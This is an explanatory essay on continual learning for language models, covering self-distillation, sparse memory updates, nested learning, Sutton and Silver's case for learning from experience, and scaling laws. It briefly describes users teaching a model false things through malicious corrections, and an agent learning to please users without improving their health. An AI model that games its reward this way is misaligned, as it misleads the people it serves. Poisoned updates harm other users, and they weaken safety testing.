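Patel's case for changing the weights starts from a limit on RL with verifiable rewards. Developers are betting that practice on millions of checkable tasks will produce a general problem-solver. He argues that the tasks must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can reset them and run many attempts from the same starting point. Coding tasks are grindable because a thousand agents can each get an identical copy of the software. An Amazon purchase is just as easy to check, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Patel thinks this is one reason models had improved more slowly at using computers than at writing code.

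Copies of websites can solve that problem, though they take a lot of work to build, but nobody can build a copy of an election, a lawsuit or a new business. The results of these events may take months or years to arrive, and nobody can rerun the events with one decision changed. Ordinary RL depends on such repetition.

According to Patel, 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to serving users, and the model learns nothing from it. A developer could use this work to find out how organisations really operate and which mistakes the model tends to make in them. Patel imagines a model that works alongside someone for a week. If the person gives it a thumbs up, the developer distils what it learned into the base model that everyone uses. The model would gradually get better at jobs similar to those it already knew, then at jobs similar to the new ones.

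Patel concedes that skills from resettable tasks might transfer to everything else, which would make much of this unnecessary. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge, now chief technology officer of the developer Zyphra, said that RL already produces some transfer of this kind. He said that weak transfer combined with a failure to solve continual learning could keep AI from transforming the world by 2036, but he thought this outcome unlikely.

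A single thumbs up could teach the model little by itself. In Patel's plan, the model has to learn from another source, and the thumbs up only determines whether the developer keeps what the model learned.

### The model as its own teacher

A model usually does better when its context contains useful information, such as a worked example or a colleague's correction. On-policy self-distillation trains it to do as well without that information. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, start with a prompt x and a demonstration c of how to answer it. The student sees only the prompt. The teacher is a copy of the same model that sees both the prompt and the demonstration. The rest works like other on-policy distillation:

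Loss = E[Σₜ KL(student given x ‖ teacher given x and c)], where the student writes the answer

This is reverse KL, although forward KL worked better in practice. The loss is also equivalent to RL with the reward

R = log p(y | x, c) − log p(y | x)

which is positive when the demonstration makes the student's answer more likely. The reward splits into one part for each token. If the demonstration raises a token's probability from 20% to 60%, that token gets +1.10, and if it lowers the probability to 5%, the token gets −1.39. The model therefore gets detailed feedback without a test suite, and a single attempt at each prompt is enough. That suits work that happens only once.

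The method needs a teacher that outperforms the student. In a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5 7B succeeded on 42% of requests without a demonstration and on all of them with one. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than a model trained by SFT did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26. Larger changes tend to cause more forgetting, so there is good reason to expect less forgetting with this method than with SFT.

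Shenfeld and colleagues trained the model separately on three tasks and measured its older abilities with six general tests, on which it had averaged 65.5 before this training.

| New task | Score before | After SFT | After self-distillation | Older abilities after SFT | Older abilities after self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Choosing software tools | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
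| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

The averages obscure a drop in instruction following after the chemistry training, where the score fell from 74.3 to 66.8 with self-distillation and to 35.3 with SFT. When the team trained one model on all three tasks in turn, it lost each skill soon after moving to the next with SFT but kept all three with self-distillation.

Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from its context. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-weight model, four points better with 7 billion weights and seven points better with 14 billion. It did not work well for turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons first. Models trained this way forget little partly because the training makes only small changes to them, which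 would be a drawback for a task that required very different behavior.

### Learning from corrections

Users seldom write an ideal answer, but they do complain, and software produces error messages. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the teacher can get its extra information either before or after the student's attempt. *A Brief Overview* (2026) lists compiler errors, failed tests and human criticism as possible sources.

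*Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs* (2026) describes the whole loop for a stream of user requests. The student answers each request once and receives feedback. The teacher computes probabilities for the same answer with the feedback in its context, and the student is trained towards those probabilities. The teacher's weights then move slightly towards the student's before the next request.

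The kind of feedback matters a good deal. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, gave the teacher a critic model's comments on each step of the student's reasoning. The student scored 5.27 points higher than when the teacher was given the reference solution, and 16.11 points higher than when it was trained using GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward. The comments mostly changed the tokens where the reasoning had failed. Few users would review a model's work this thoroughly, so a developer would probably need a critic model too.

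*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) notes that some of this research claims near-seamless continual learning. In *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026), Zuin, Huet and colleagues checked such claims with 1,200 training runs on two models and five tasks. Two of the tasks contradicted what the models already knew. One used base nine for all arithmetic, and the other rotated the compass directions by 90 degrees. A company with unusual conventions might pose a similar problem.

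For the same amount of learning, self-distillation preserved more general ability than SFT in 17 of 20 configurations with Qwen2.5 7B and 14 of 20 with Ministral 3 3B. But SFT learned the most in nearly every case, though it reduced general ability by 3 to 21 points. The exceptions were chemistry and tool use with Qwen2.5 7B, which Shenfeld and colleagues had used in their tests. Their finding that self-distillation learns more and forgets less does not seem to extend far beyond those cases.

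The speed at which the teacher follows the student turned out to be important. After each update,

new teacher = (1 − α) · old teacher + α · student

With α at zero, the teacher never benefits from what the student has learned, but with a high α, it picks up the student's errors and passes them back. For base-nine arithmetic on Qwen, tuning α raised accuracy by 42 points and lowered general ability by only 0.6 points. At α = 0.25, accuracy on every task ended at or below its level before training. The best value depended on the task and the model. Researchers can search for it in an experiment, but a model that learns from thousands of different workplaces would need either a value that is safe for all of them or a way to find one as it learns.

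When a task conflicted with the student's existing behavior, letting the teacher write the answers also helped, typically adding 8 points. The student's own attempts stayed too close to what it already did. This weakens the case for training a model only on its own answers, at least when it has to unlearn something. Earlier training may also matter, since Song's unified models learned a new coding task better than the staged one did.

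### Changing only a few weights

Because different abilities share the same weights, another approach is to change as few weights as possible. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a Meta model with 1.3 billion weights, in which one of the 22 layers has a memory of a million slots. Each token reads only 32 slots in each of four lookups.

Training every slot that a new fact touches still caused forgetting, probably because some slots do general work such as grammar. The team therefore scored the slots with a formula from document search:

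Score = (slot's share of the reads in this batch) · log[(B + 1) / (b + 1)]

B is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, here 1,000, and b is the number of those batches for which the model reads the slot. If it reads the slot for all 1,000, the logarithm is zero and the training program can't choose the slot, however often the model reads it for the new fact. If it reads the slot for only nine, the logarithm is 4.6. The training program changes the 500 slots with the highest scores and freezes everything else.

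The team taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, and by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. With sparse updates the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well as with the other two methods.

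Lin's model had its memory layer from the start of pre-training, which most models do not. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, added one to a model with half a billion weights that had already been trained. Its score on medical exam questions rose by 2.5 points, and its scores on older abilities changed by at most about a point. With LoRA or full fine-tuning, the model forgot more but also learned more. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) likewise found that the balance between learning and forgetting depends on the task. Separate facts probably fit into separate memory slots much better than a skill such as negotiation, which draws on many abilities at once.

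### Layers that learn at different speeds

*Nested Learning* changes the design of the network itself. In an ordinary language model, the attention layers respond to every new token but lose what they picked up when the context ends. The feed-forward layers, which hold much of the model's knowledge, never change after training. Behrouz and colleagues fill the gap between these extremes with a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different intervals. A block with interval C keeps its weights fixed for C steps and then applies all the changes it has collected:

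θ ← θ − Σ η · ∇Loss, summed over the last C steps

θ stands for the block's weights and η for its learning rate. With update intervals of 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, the fast block changes ten times for each change in the slow one. If the fast block overwrites something useful, the slow block may still have it and can help restore it. Only a small part of the model changes at one time, which limits the extra computation.

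In one test, models had to learn to translate from two new languages, Manchu and Kalamang, using material in their context. An ordinary model could learn either language alone, but when it learned one after the other, its performance fell almost to its level without any material. A version with three extra levels of memory nearly matched the scores for learning each language alone.

The design did not seem to harm general ability. With 1.3 billion weights, the team's full architecture, Hope, averaged 58.0 on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 53.4 for a standard design trained on the same 100 billion tokens. These models are very small by current standards, and learning two languages in sequence is a much smaller test than years of work. Behrouz and colleagues say that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general.

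### Sleep and dreams

A model could also rehearse between tasks. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to *Nested Learning*, describes a model that alternates between waking periods, when it takes in new data, and sleep, when it works on what it already has.

Sleep begins just before a fast block is due to change. The program computes the block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet. It first adds a small set of extra weights to the next, slower block and trains only those, so that the updated model will behave like the model before the update. Then it applies the change. This moves the old knowledge into the slower, more stable block without overwriting anything there, but each period of sleep requires more extra weights. With this step alone, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights did better than the original Hope at sorting customer messages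 and encyclopedia entries into a growing list of categories.

In the second part of sleep, which the paper calls dreaming, the model writes its own practice material about a recent task. The program picks the examples likely to change the model most, along with a few at random, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. An example gets a reward of 1 if its copy then does better at the task, and 0 if not. The model gradually learns to write material it can learn from. However, this method requires a way to measure improvement at the task, and many real jobs have none.

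Patel describes a more ambitious kind of dreaming, in which the model builds a simulation of a user's work and practises there. He points to EfficientZero, which could probably beat a human novice at an Atari game after two hours of play because it ran through dozens of imagined games for each step of the real one. He admits that an office is far harder to simulate than a video game, and calls the idea much more speculative than self-distillation. A model that misunderstood a workplace would practise in a simulation containing the same misunderstanding.

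### What the start-ups have announced

Investors are already funding companies that want to replace current training methods. Jerry Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026 after seven years, saying he could no longer do this kind of basic research there. His company with Rohan Anil, Core Automation, wants to develop learning algorithms that go beyond pre-training and RL, and network designs that scale better than today's. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, the company plans to start by automating its own research. The announcement described the company's aims but included no experimental results. In August 2026, Axios described Core Automation as a developer of continual-learning models and reported that it was seeking up to $500 million.

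Adaption Labs, which Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy founded after leaving the AI company Cohere, has raised $50 million for a plan that mostly avoids changing the weights. *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company is considering two main methods. One keeps a collection of small trained add-ons and chooses the right one for each request. The other adjusts the probabilities of the model's next words to suit the task. Hooker also wants the system to learn from how people use it and to use more computing power on harder problems. She, too, described goals, not test results. If the main weights never change, the system avoids most of the forgetting problem, but it can adapt only as far as its add-ons and adjustments allow.

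### Would a longer context be enough?

Many people at the large laboratories doubt that a model's weights need to change after release. According to Patel, they argue that models learn slowly in training, but the developer pays for that only once. Models also learn quickly within a conversation, and they are getting better at it. If a new employee needs six months to become useful, a developer could perhaps fit six months of experience into the model's context.

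For plain facts, there is good evidence that looking them up works at least as well as training a model on them. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on natural disasters from 2025 and asked it detailed questions. It got every detail right 89% of the time after self-distillation and 80% after SFT. Without this training, the model scored 91% when a search tool gave it the right article. Looking facts up also caused no forgetting, though the test assumed a perfect search tool, which no company has.

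Six months of experience would be much harder to keep in a model's context. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context, so a million tokens would take about 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's weights. In pre-training, by comparison, the model has only about 0.075 bits of weights for each token it learned from, some 35 million times less. This ratio exaggerates the difference in knowledge, since much of the working memory is redundant and newer designs compress it, but it does show that training greatly condenses the data. Patel thinks this kind of condensing is part of how people form general ideas.

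Performance can also worsen as the context grows. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel that this can happen when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. Patel sees this as a sign that practice on short tasks doesn't prepare a model for long ones. It could equally mean that developers should train on longer contexts, which Microsoft and others already do.

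I expect facts and personal preferences to stay in text, where they are easy to correct. Changing the weights makes more sense for skills that take many attempts to learn, and for lessons that thousands of users would otherwise have to teach separately.

### Whose experience, and whose model?

Lambert doubts that people should want models that learn from them. He says the closest thing today is a feed like TikTok's, which can infer someone's interests within minutes. A company-owned model that learned as fast from private conversations would be far more powerful, and he considers that close to dangerous. He would prefer models that remember past chats or learn on a person's own device.

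If a shared model learns from one law firm's documents, it might reveal something about them to another firm. It is also much harder for an administrator to remove a fact from the model's weights than to delete a note.

Users could also teach the model false things on purpose. Self-distillation is especially vulnerable because it relies on the teacher's extra information making the teacher better. If that information is a malicious correction, the student learns to behave as though the correction were true. Learning from a few examples, which is the aim of this research, would also make attacks easier, because one person has little influence on a model that needs millions of examples. Safety testing would be harder too, since the weights in use a month after a test would not be the ones that passed it.

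A separate model for each customer would keep customers' data apart but cost more to serve. A provider can now load one set of weights and use it to answer many people, whereas a private copy of a 70-billion-weight model would take up about 140 gigabytes per customer. Small add-ons like LoRA's would need far less space, though they also store less information. Lambert points out that economies of scale push the large laboratories towards serving many users with a few models.

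### Can a frozen model learn how to learn?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a different argument against relying on context. He argues that a model cannot acquire the ability to keep learning by imitating people who have it. To imitate someone who spends years developing a new science, a model with frozen weights would have to predict what that person will think after all those years of learning. Byrnes says the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm produces after millions of steps is to run the steps and actually change the weights, in which case the system is itself learning rather than imitating a learner.

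He believes the same holds for RL with verifiable rewards, so more practice tasks would not help. He also does not expect a long context to make up for it, because he thinks a model can use a set of ideas fluently only if nearly all of them are already in its weights. He expects a model to fail if its context is full of new concepts that all depend on one another. He therefore doubts that frozen models in a sealed box could invent whole new fields, even with very long contexts and the equivalent of a century to work in.

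The experiments so far don't test anything on that scale. Qwen's jump from 42% to 100% with a demonstration shows that context can be enough for a narrow task. The ordinary model's failure to keep two languages apart fits Byrnes's view better, but adding memory levels largely fixed the problem. His argument is also more about inventing a science than about learning how one office files its invoices, and most of the jobs Patel describes are between the two.

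If Byrnes is right, developers need weights that change, so his argument partly supports Patel. He accepts that self-distillation would count as real continual learning, but predicts that a closed system of language models could not use it to develop useful new concepts and train them into its own weights. When someone pointed to a successful AI system for mathematics, he replied that it relied on a proof checker to determine what was true. A model that learns from its users isn't closed in this sense either, because it receives their corrections and real-world results. His prediction is therefore a bigger problem for models that would learn mainly from their own dreams than for models that learn from users.

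## Learning from experience instead of human text

Most researchers who want models to keep learning after release would still start them on human text. Richard Sutton and David Silver doubt that human text is the right foundation. Sutton helped invent reinforcement learning and shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for that work. Silver, his former student, led the development of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Silver had left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. In July, Sutton and Khurram Javed, another of his former students, founded Oak Lab in Toronto.

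### The limits of human judgement

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities but probably can't go far beyond them, because future theorems and technologies are not in any text yet. The supply of good text is also running out. The paper's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then produced a hundred million more through reinforcement learning with a proof checker.

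Silver and Sutton see a similar limit in human ratings. If an expert scores a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it, the assistant can't discover that a plan the expert disliked would have worked. They would instead use "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens afterwards, such as a change in resting heart rate or an exam result. People can still supply these rewards, for example by reporting how a cake tasted after eating it rather than judging the recipe.

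No single measurement would suit a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton sketch a scheme with two levels. At the lower level, a neural network combines the available measurements into one reward, depending on what the user asked for, and the agent learns to increase that reward. At the upper level, the user's satisfaction gradually changes how the network combines the measurements. This lets people correct a badly chosen reward, but it also makes the reward depend on human judgement again. An agent asked to improve a user's health could learn to please the user without improving their health. Silver and Sutton accept that the scheme doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

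Silver and Sutton's forecast has partly come true within staged training, because RL now uses more computing power than pre-training at the leading laboratories. They also wrote that progress from human data was clearly slowing, but since early 2026 the loss figures that Cotra and Denain collected from OpenAI's models suggest the opposite.

### A world larger than any learner

Sutton and Javed give a more general argument, which they call the big world hypothesis, in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. The world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents. Two systems of equal size can't fully model each other, so neither can fully model a world that includes both. Every agent has to rely on rough approximations, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world it is in. When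 the agent moves or its surroundings change, it has to learn again.

Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake" because a program that generates training data describes a small, simplified world. Javed adds that people have to decide which synthetic data is worth having. A company that wanted a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, would first need experts who understood the problem well enough to design the data, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights would not need those experts.

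One of the interviewers, Sonya Huang, objected that several self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and do well. Javed answered that large teams of engineers built those simulators and kept correcting them to match real roads. He accepts simulation, but wants the agent to learn its own simulator so that the agent can correct its errors itself.

The argument supports some form of lasting adaptation, but it does not show that human text is a bad place to start, and neither Javed nor Sutton says so when pressed. Javed is happy with "as much pre-training as we want" as long as learning continues afterwards. Sutton calls language models an amazing breakthrough that covers perhaps a quarter of intelligence. They object mainly to freezing the weights. But they also think today's models would have to be retrained from scratch, because the algorithms they want have to learn how to learn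 while acquiring knowledge.

### How the OaK design would work

The company takes its name from OaK, which stands for Options and Knowledge. *The OaK Architecture* (2025), from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), describes OaK as an RL agent that has a learned model of its world and whose components all keep learning. The agent forms new abstractions by repeating five steps indefinitely.

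The agent first constructs features, which are internal units that respond to some pattern in its experience. A household robot might develop one that is active whenever it is holding a full kettle. The agent then sets itself the small task of reaching a situation where that feature is strongly active, without losing much reward on the way. By practising, it learns an option, which is a way of acting together with a rule for when to stop. Filling the kettle would be a single option, even though it takes hundreds of movements.

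Next, the agent learns a model of the option, which predicts the situation it will end in and the reward collected along the way. The last step is planning with these models. The value of a situation s is

V(s) = max over options o of E[reward during o + V(situation where o ends)]

Most reinforcement learning systems discount later rewards. A robot can plan how to make a cup of tea by chaining together predictions for filling, boiling and pouring, without predicting every movement of its arm. Features that help with planning are worth keeping, and an agent can build further features from them.

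No person chooses the abstractions, which Javed compares to the private vocabulary of elite athletes, who often have odd names for very specific movements, or no name at all if they train alone. Sutton wants a single design to handle both tiny movements and large plans, such as flying to another city.

Sutton overstates in the interview when he says that nobody in the field has yet learned a model and then planned with it. Silver and others did so in 2019 with MuZero, a program for Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, and Silver and Sutton's essay cites the work. Javed's narrower claim, that nobody has done it with abstractions the system discovered for itself, is easier to defend.

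### Keeping a network able to learn

All of this depends on a neural network that can learn from one stream of experience for years. Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" and proposes two changes. The first gives every weight its own learning rate:

wᵢ ← wᵢ − αᵢ · ∂Loss/∂wᵢ

The agent also learns each step size αᵢ, using new experience to check whether a larger or smaller step would have led to better predictions. Most weights would end up with tiny steps, so a new example would barely change them. Standard optimisers instead set each step from recent gradients alone.

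The second change deals with a different problem, loss of plasticity. A network trained for a long time on changing tasks can become worse at learning anything new. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues studied this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Nature, 2024). They trained an image network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell apart two kinds of object from the ImageNet collection. The later pairs were no harder than the earlier ones, but with ordinary training, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves.

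Ordinary training starts with random weights, and Sutton's explanation is that the network gradually uses up this initial variety. Continual backpropagation keeps adding more. For each unit, the program keeps a running estimate of its usefulness:

u ← η · u + (1 − η) · |h| · Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's current output, the sum covers its outgoing weights, and η is slightly below 1, so the score changes slowly. A unit that is rarely active, or that hardly affects the next layer, gets a low score. At regular intervals the program resets a few of the lowest-scoring units, giving them new random incoming weights and setting their outgoing weights to zero so that they don't change the network's answers at first. The program doesn't replace new units for a while, because they start with the lowest scores. At a rate of one unit in 10,000 per update, it replaces one unit in a 500-unit layer about every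 20 updates. With this method the network kept its ability to learn throughout the series.

The experiment provides good evidence about plasticity but little about forgetting, because it measured accuracy only on the current pair of objects. A network could do well on the 2,000th pair and remember nothing of the first. The per-weight learning rates are meant to prevent such forgetting, and Sutton hopes to get the two methods working well together in the next couple of years. The image network was also tiny compared with a language model.

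Javed expects results to get worse before they get better, which he thinks makes the approach nearly impossible for a large laboratory with a product to sell. Oak Lab's long-term target is a trillion-weight model that learns while running on 20 watts. Javed admits that current memory chips would use more than that just to store the weights. Sutton bases his estimate on efficiency doubling every 18 months, a gain of about 100 times in ten years but only 10 times in five. At that rate, the model would have to run on 2,000 watts today to reach 20 watts in ten years.

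### Watching a choice and making one

Sutton's criticism of imitation has an exact counterpart in probability theory. *Shaking the foundations*, a 2021 report from DeepMind, illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on records of the expert correctly learns that the prize is in whichever box the expert opens.

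Now the model has to choose, without knowing where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random, because the expert opened each box half the time. If it treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. It would have been equally certain about box 2. The correct probabilities are

P(prize in box 1 | the expert opened box 1) = 1

P(prize in box 1 | the model opened box 1) = ½

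The expert's action is informative because it depended on knowledge that the model lacks. When the model acts, it should learn only from what it finds in the box, because its own action gives it no information.

The report also describes a test of this with five slot machines, where the expert knows which one pays best. An imitator that treated its own past choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. In one run, it played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although that machine paid only five times and machine 1 was the best. When the imitator used only the payouts as evidence, it came to favour the best machine in all three runs.

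Language models can make the same mistake in conversation. After writing that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers, a model may treat its own sentence as evidence that the restaurant does. The problem disappears when the model has access to everything the expert knew, so fuller contexts help. Another remedy is to train the model in situations that its own actions led to, with corrections from someone who knows the right action.

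Nando de Freitas, one of the researchers behind the DeepMind report, proposed in June 2026 to replace the separate stages with a single stream of interaction. Backlist's *AI training is stuck in a Frankenstein multi-stage local minimum* summarises the plan as replacing pre-training, post-training, RL and the software that connects models to tools with continual interaction and causal training. Causal training presumably means that a model learns from both other people's actions and the results of its own, but keeps the two kinds of evidence apart. This would go further than Song's unified training, which mixes the sources but still prepares most of them in advance. It would also treat text differently, as something the agent observes. The agent would learn from a web page what people write, without having to write the same.

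Existing RL already addresses part of this problem. The robotics researcher Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, believes that long RL training has mostly removed hallucination and models' tendency to treat their own earlier mistakes as correct. Even if he overstates the effect, the causal argument is stronger against pure imitation than against current training methods, which include RL.

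### Learning from consequences without a reward

Wolfe, in *Agentic World Models*, describes a single reward per task. A language agent also sees a result after every click, such as a new page or an error message, and it can learn to predict that result.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues at Meta and Ohio State University tested this idea in *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2026), which first appeared in October 2025 and responds directly to Silver and Sutton. They wanted a method for environments with no reliable reward, such as a website that accepts a form without showing whether every field was right.

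The usual substitute is SFT on an expert's actions, but the training data may not contain the situations the agent reaches once it strays from the expert's path. An agent that matches the expert at 95% of steps has only a 36% chance of staying on the path for 20 steps.

Zhang and colleagues go back to each situation in the expert's record and have the model propose several other actions. They carry these out and save what happens. The first of their two methods trains the model to predict the results:

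Loss = −Σ log p(next state | state, action)

An agent that books flights, for example, might enter an impossible date, and the next state would include the error message. Since actions and states are both text, predicting the next state is ordinary next-token prediction, with up to ten times as many examples as the expert's record provides. The model then goes through the usual SFT on the expert's actions. In the second method, self-reflection, the model compares the expert's action with its own alternatives and their results. It explains in writing why the expert's choice was better, then trains on the explanation followed by the expert's action.

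The team tried both methods in eight environments, including websites, household navigation, tool use and long-range planning. Before any RL, both methods did better than SFT alone in every environment and in unfamiliar situations, and they matched or beat it with half the expert data or less. Where a program could check success, the team then ran RL from the different checkpoints. The models with early experience finished substantially ahead of those that had only imitated the expert. This result is more important than the gains before RL, because several of the leads described earlier shrank or reversed after RL.

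The method doesn't need a reward, but it still needs an expert to supply every starting point and the data for the final stage of training. It also requires an environment that the researchers can reset, so it has the same trouble with live websites as RL. In practice, it adds a stage between mid-training and SFT. The experiments show that predicting consequences is useful, which supports Sutton, but they keep the staged training that he wants to replace.

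Learning directly in the real world is harder still. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) describes two obstacles. Interaction is expensive, and RL becomes unstable when a model learns from actions that a much older version of it took. Privacy and safety concerns can rule out practice even in fully digital settings. The paper proposes a learned simulator that supplies the results of actions, the rewards and the tasks. This is close to what Javed wants, provided the agent keeps correcting the simulator from its own experience.

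### Where would the first reward come from?

Patel replied to Sutton in the post *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. According to the summary in *Continual learning*, he accepts that language models learn inefficiently and stop learning too soon, but he considers imitation a necessary first step towards RL, much as fossil fuels came before renewable energy.

A rough calculation supports him, at least for language. With a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, a model with random weights has roughly one chance in 3 × 10²⁶ of producing a particular five-token answer for RL to reinforce. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, learned Go and chess without human games, but it played against itself, so nearly every game of Go had a winner and gave it a signal to learn from. Essays and legal briefs have no comparable win or loss. AlphaProof also began with human proofs.

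Sutton replies that animals learn to walk without ever seeing examples of how to move their muscles, and that squirrels always get into the bird feeder. Huang answers that squirrels can't prove theorems, and that people who want to prove theorems go to school. Sutton accepts that language and culture matter a great deal, and Javed would include them in an agent's experience. The agent would then still learn from human text, so the disagreement is about whether it should learn by predicting the text or by using it to achieve something.

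Vedder argues that robotics is adopting staged training, although it is one of the likelier fields for experience to replace imitation soon. Robots have no internet full of recorded movements to copy, and friction and wear are hard to put into words. Laboratories nevertheless pre-train on recordings of people and of robots under human control, then fine-tune on cases where a person corrects the robot's mistakes. Vedder reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which trained on such recordings, can control robots in basic tasks without further training.

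Vedder doesn't think imitation will be enough, because the robots are unreliable and people can't correct them on every new task. He expects the fix to be RL in conventional simulators that engineers build from real settings. So he agrees with Sutton about where imitation stops working, but not about the remedy. Still, the trend is only moderate evidence against Sutton, because robotics laboratories are copying a method that worked for language. Their choice reflects what they trust today more than what would work best after ten years of research on the alternative.

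### Results that would count

Nobody has yet trained a general system mainly on its own experience, so Sutton's side has the most to prove. A better first test than raw scores, which Javed predicts will start low, would be to run an agent through a single stream of varied tasks for months. The agent should learn the thousandth task as quickly as the first and still be able to do the first. Success with a large network would be strong evidence for per-weight learning rates and continual backpropagation. If the agent also planned better using options it had discovered itself, OaK would have passed a test that no current system has passed.

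Researchers could test whether human text is the wrong foundation by starting the same continual learner from random weights and from a pre-trained model, and including the resources used in pre-training in the comparison. Patel would be right if the learner with random weights never found enough reward to start learning. Sutton's case would be much stronger if that learner caught up with the pre-trained one, or if the pre-trained one proved less able to learn because long training to imitate human text had reduced the variety in its weights.

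The test for robotics is whether robots trained by imitation and then in simulators built by engineers become reliable in homes and workplaces that nobody has simulated. If they do so with frozen weights, staged training may be enough even if the world is too big to model completely. If engineers have to do more work for every new building, Javed's objection to human-made simulators will look much stronger.

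## Predicting what a training run will produce

Before committing thousands of chips to a training run, a developer wants to know roughly how good the model will be. Researchers partly predict this with scaling laws, formulas that they fit to small or early runs and extend to larger or longer ones. Each scaling law in use today covers a single stage, so merging the stages would change the forecasts. That matters to anyone who plans around AI progress, including governments that write computing thresholds into law.

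### The pre-training law

The best-known law comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). It gives the next-token loss of a model with N weights after training on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. It is above zero because nobody can know which word a writer will choose next. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from limited text. Both shrink as N and D grow, and the exponents a and b determine how fast.

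Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For their own model Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Doubling the number of weights would lower the loss to about 1.92, while doubling the tokens would lower it to about 1.91. Either change doubles the computing, so by this formula adding text was the better use of it. No amount of computing could take the loss below 1.69. The constants apply only to similar text, tokens and network designs, so other developers have to fit their own.

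### Microsoft's ladder of models

For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI used a simpler law with one input, the cost of training C:

L = A · C^(−α) + E

The team fitted it to a "ladder" of models with the same proportions, using from 365 million to 35.6 billion weights per token. Within an experiment, every model trains on the same number of tokens per weight, so only the scale changes. Most tests of network design used 100 to 200 tokens per weight, but the final model trained on about 865, so the forecast had to extrapolate in tokens per weight as well as in scale.

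The law lets the team express any improvement as the ratio of the resources the old and new designs need to reach the same loss. If the new design needs 100 units and the law predicts that the old one would need 130, the efficiency gain is 1.3. The gain can depend on which resource the team measures. One alternative design, with experts in every layer, had a gain of 1.03 when the team counted calculations but only 0.82 when it counted training time on its own chips. Microsoft kept its existing layout, which puts experts in every second layer.

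Predictions from small models can still be wrong. For an earlier generation of models, the team compared two data mixtures, one about half code and the other with much more science. The science-heavy mixture gave small models a lower loss on unseen science text. The team then trained a model with 23 billion active weights on each mixture, for about 20 trillion tokens. The two models' loss curves on science crossed halfway through training, and the model trained on the code-heavy mixture finished with the lower loss.

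The team attributes this to two science sources that contained a lot of near-duplicate material. They made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other, and they probably helped small models but added little for a large one. Microsoft now compares mixtures at several scales. In the final selection for MAI-Thinking-1, the best candidate was still the best with 2.8 times as much computing. The earlier error is still a warning for any law that covers a whole run, because it happened within one stage, with fixed data and a single loss.

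### Why a predicted loss is not a predicted ability

A loss of 1.94 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14.4%. With twice as much training text, the predicted probability rises to about 14.8%. A developer cannot tell from either number whether the model can repair a program. The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are ordinary words and punctuation, so a model could gain or lose a rare skill with hardly any change in the loss.

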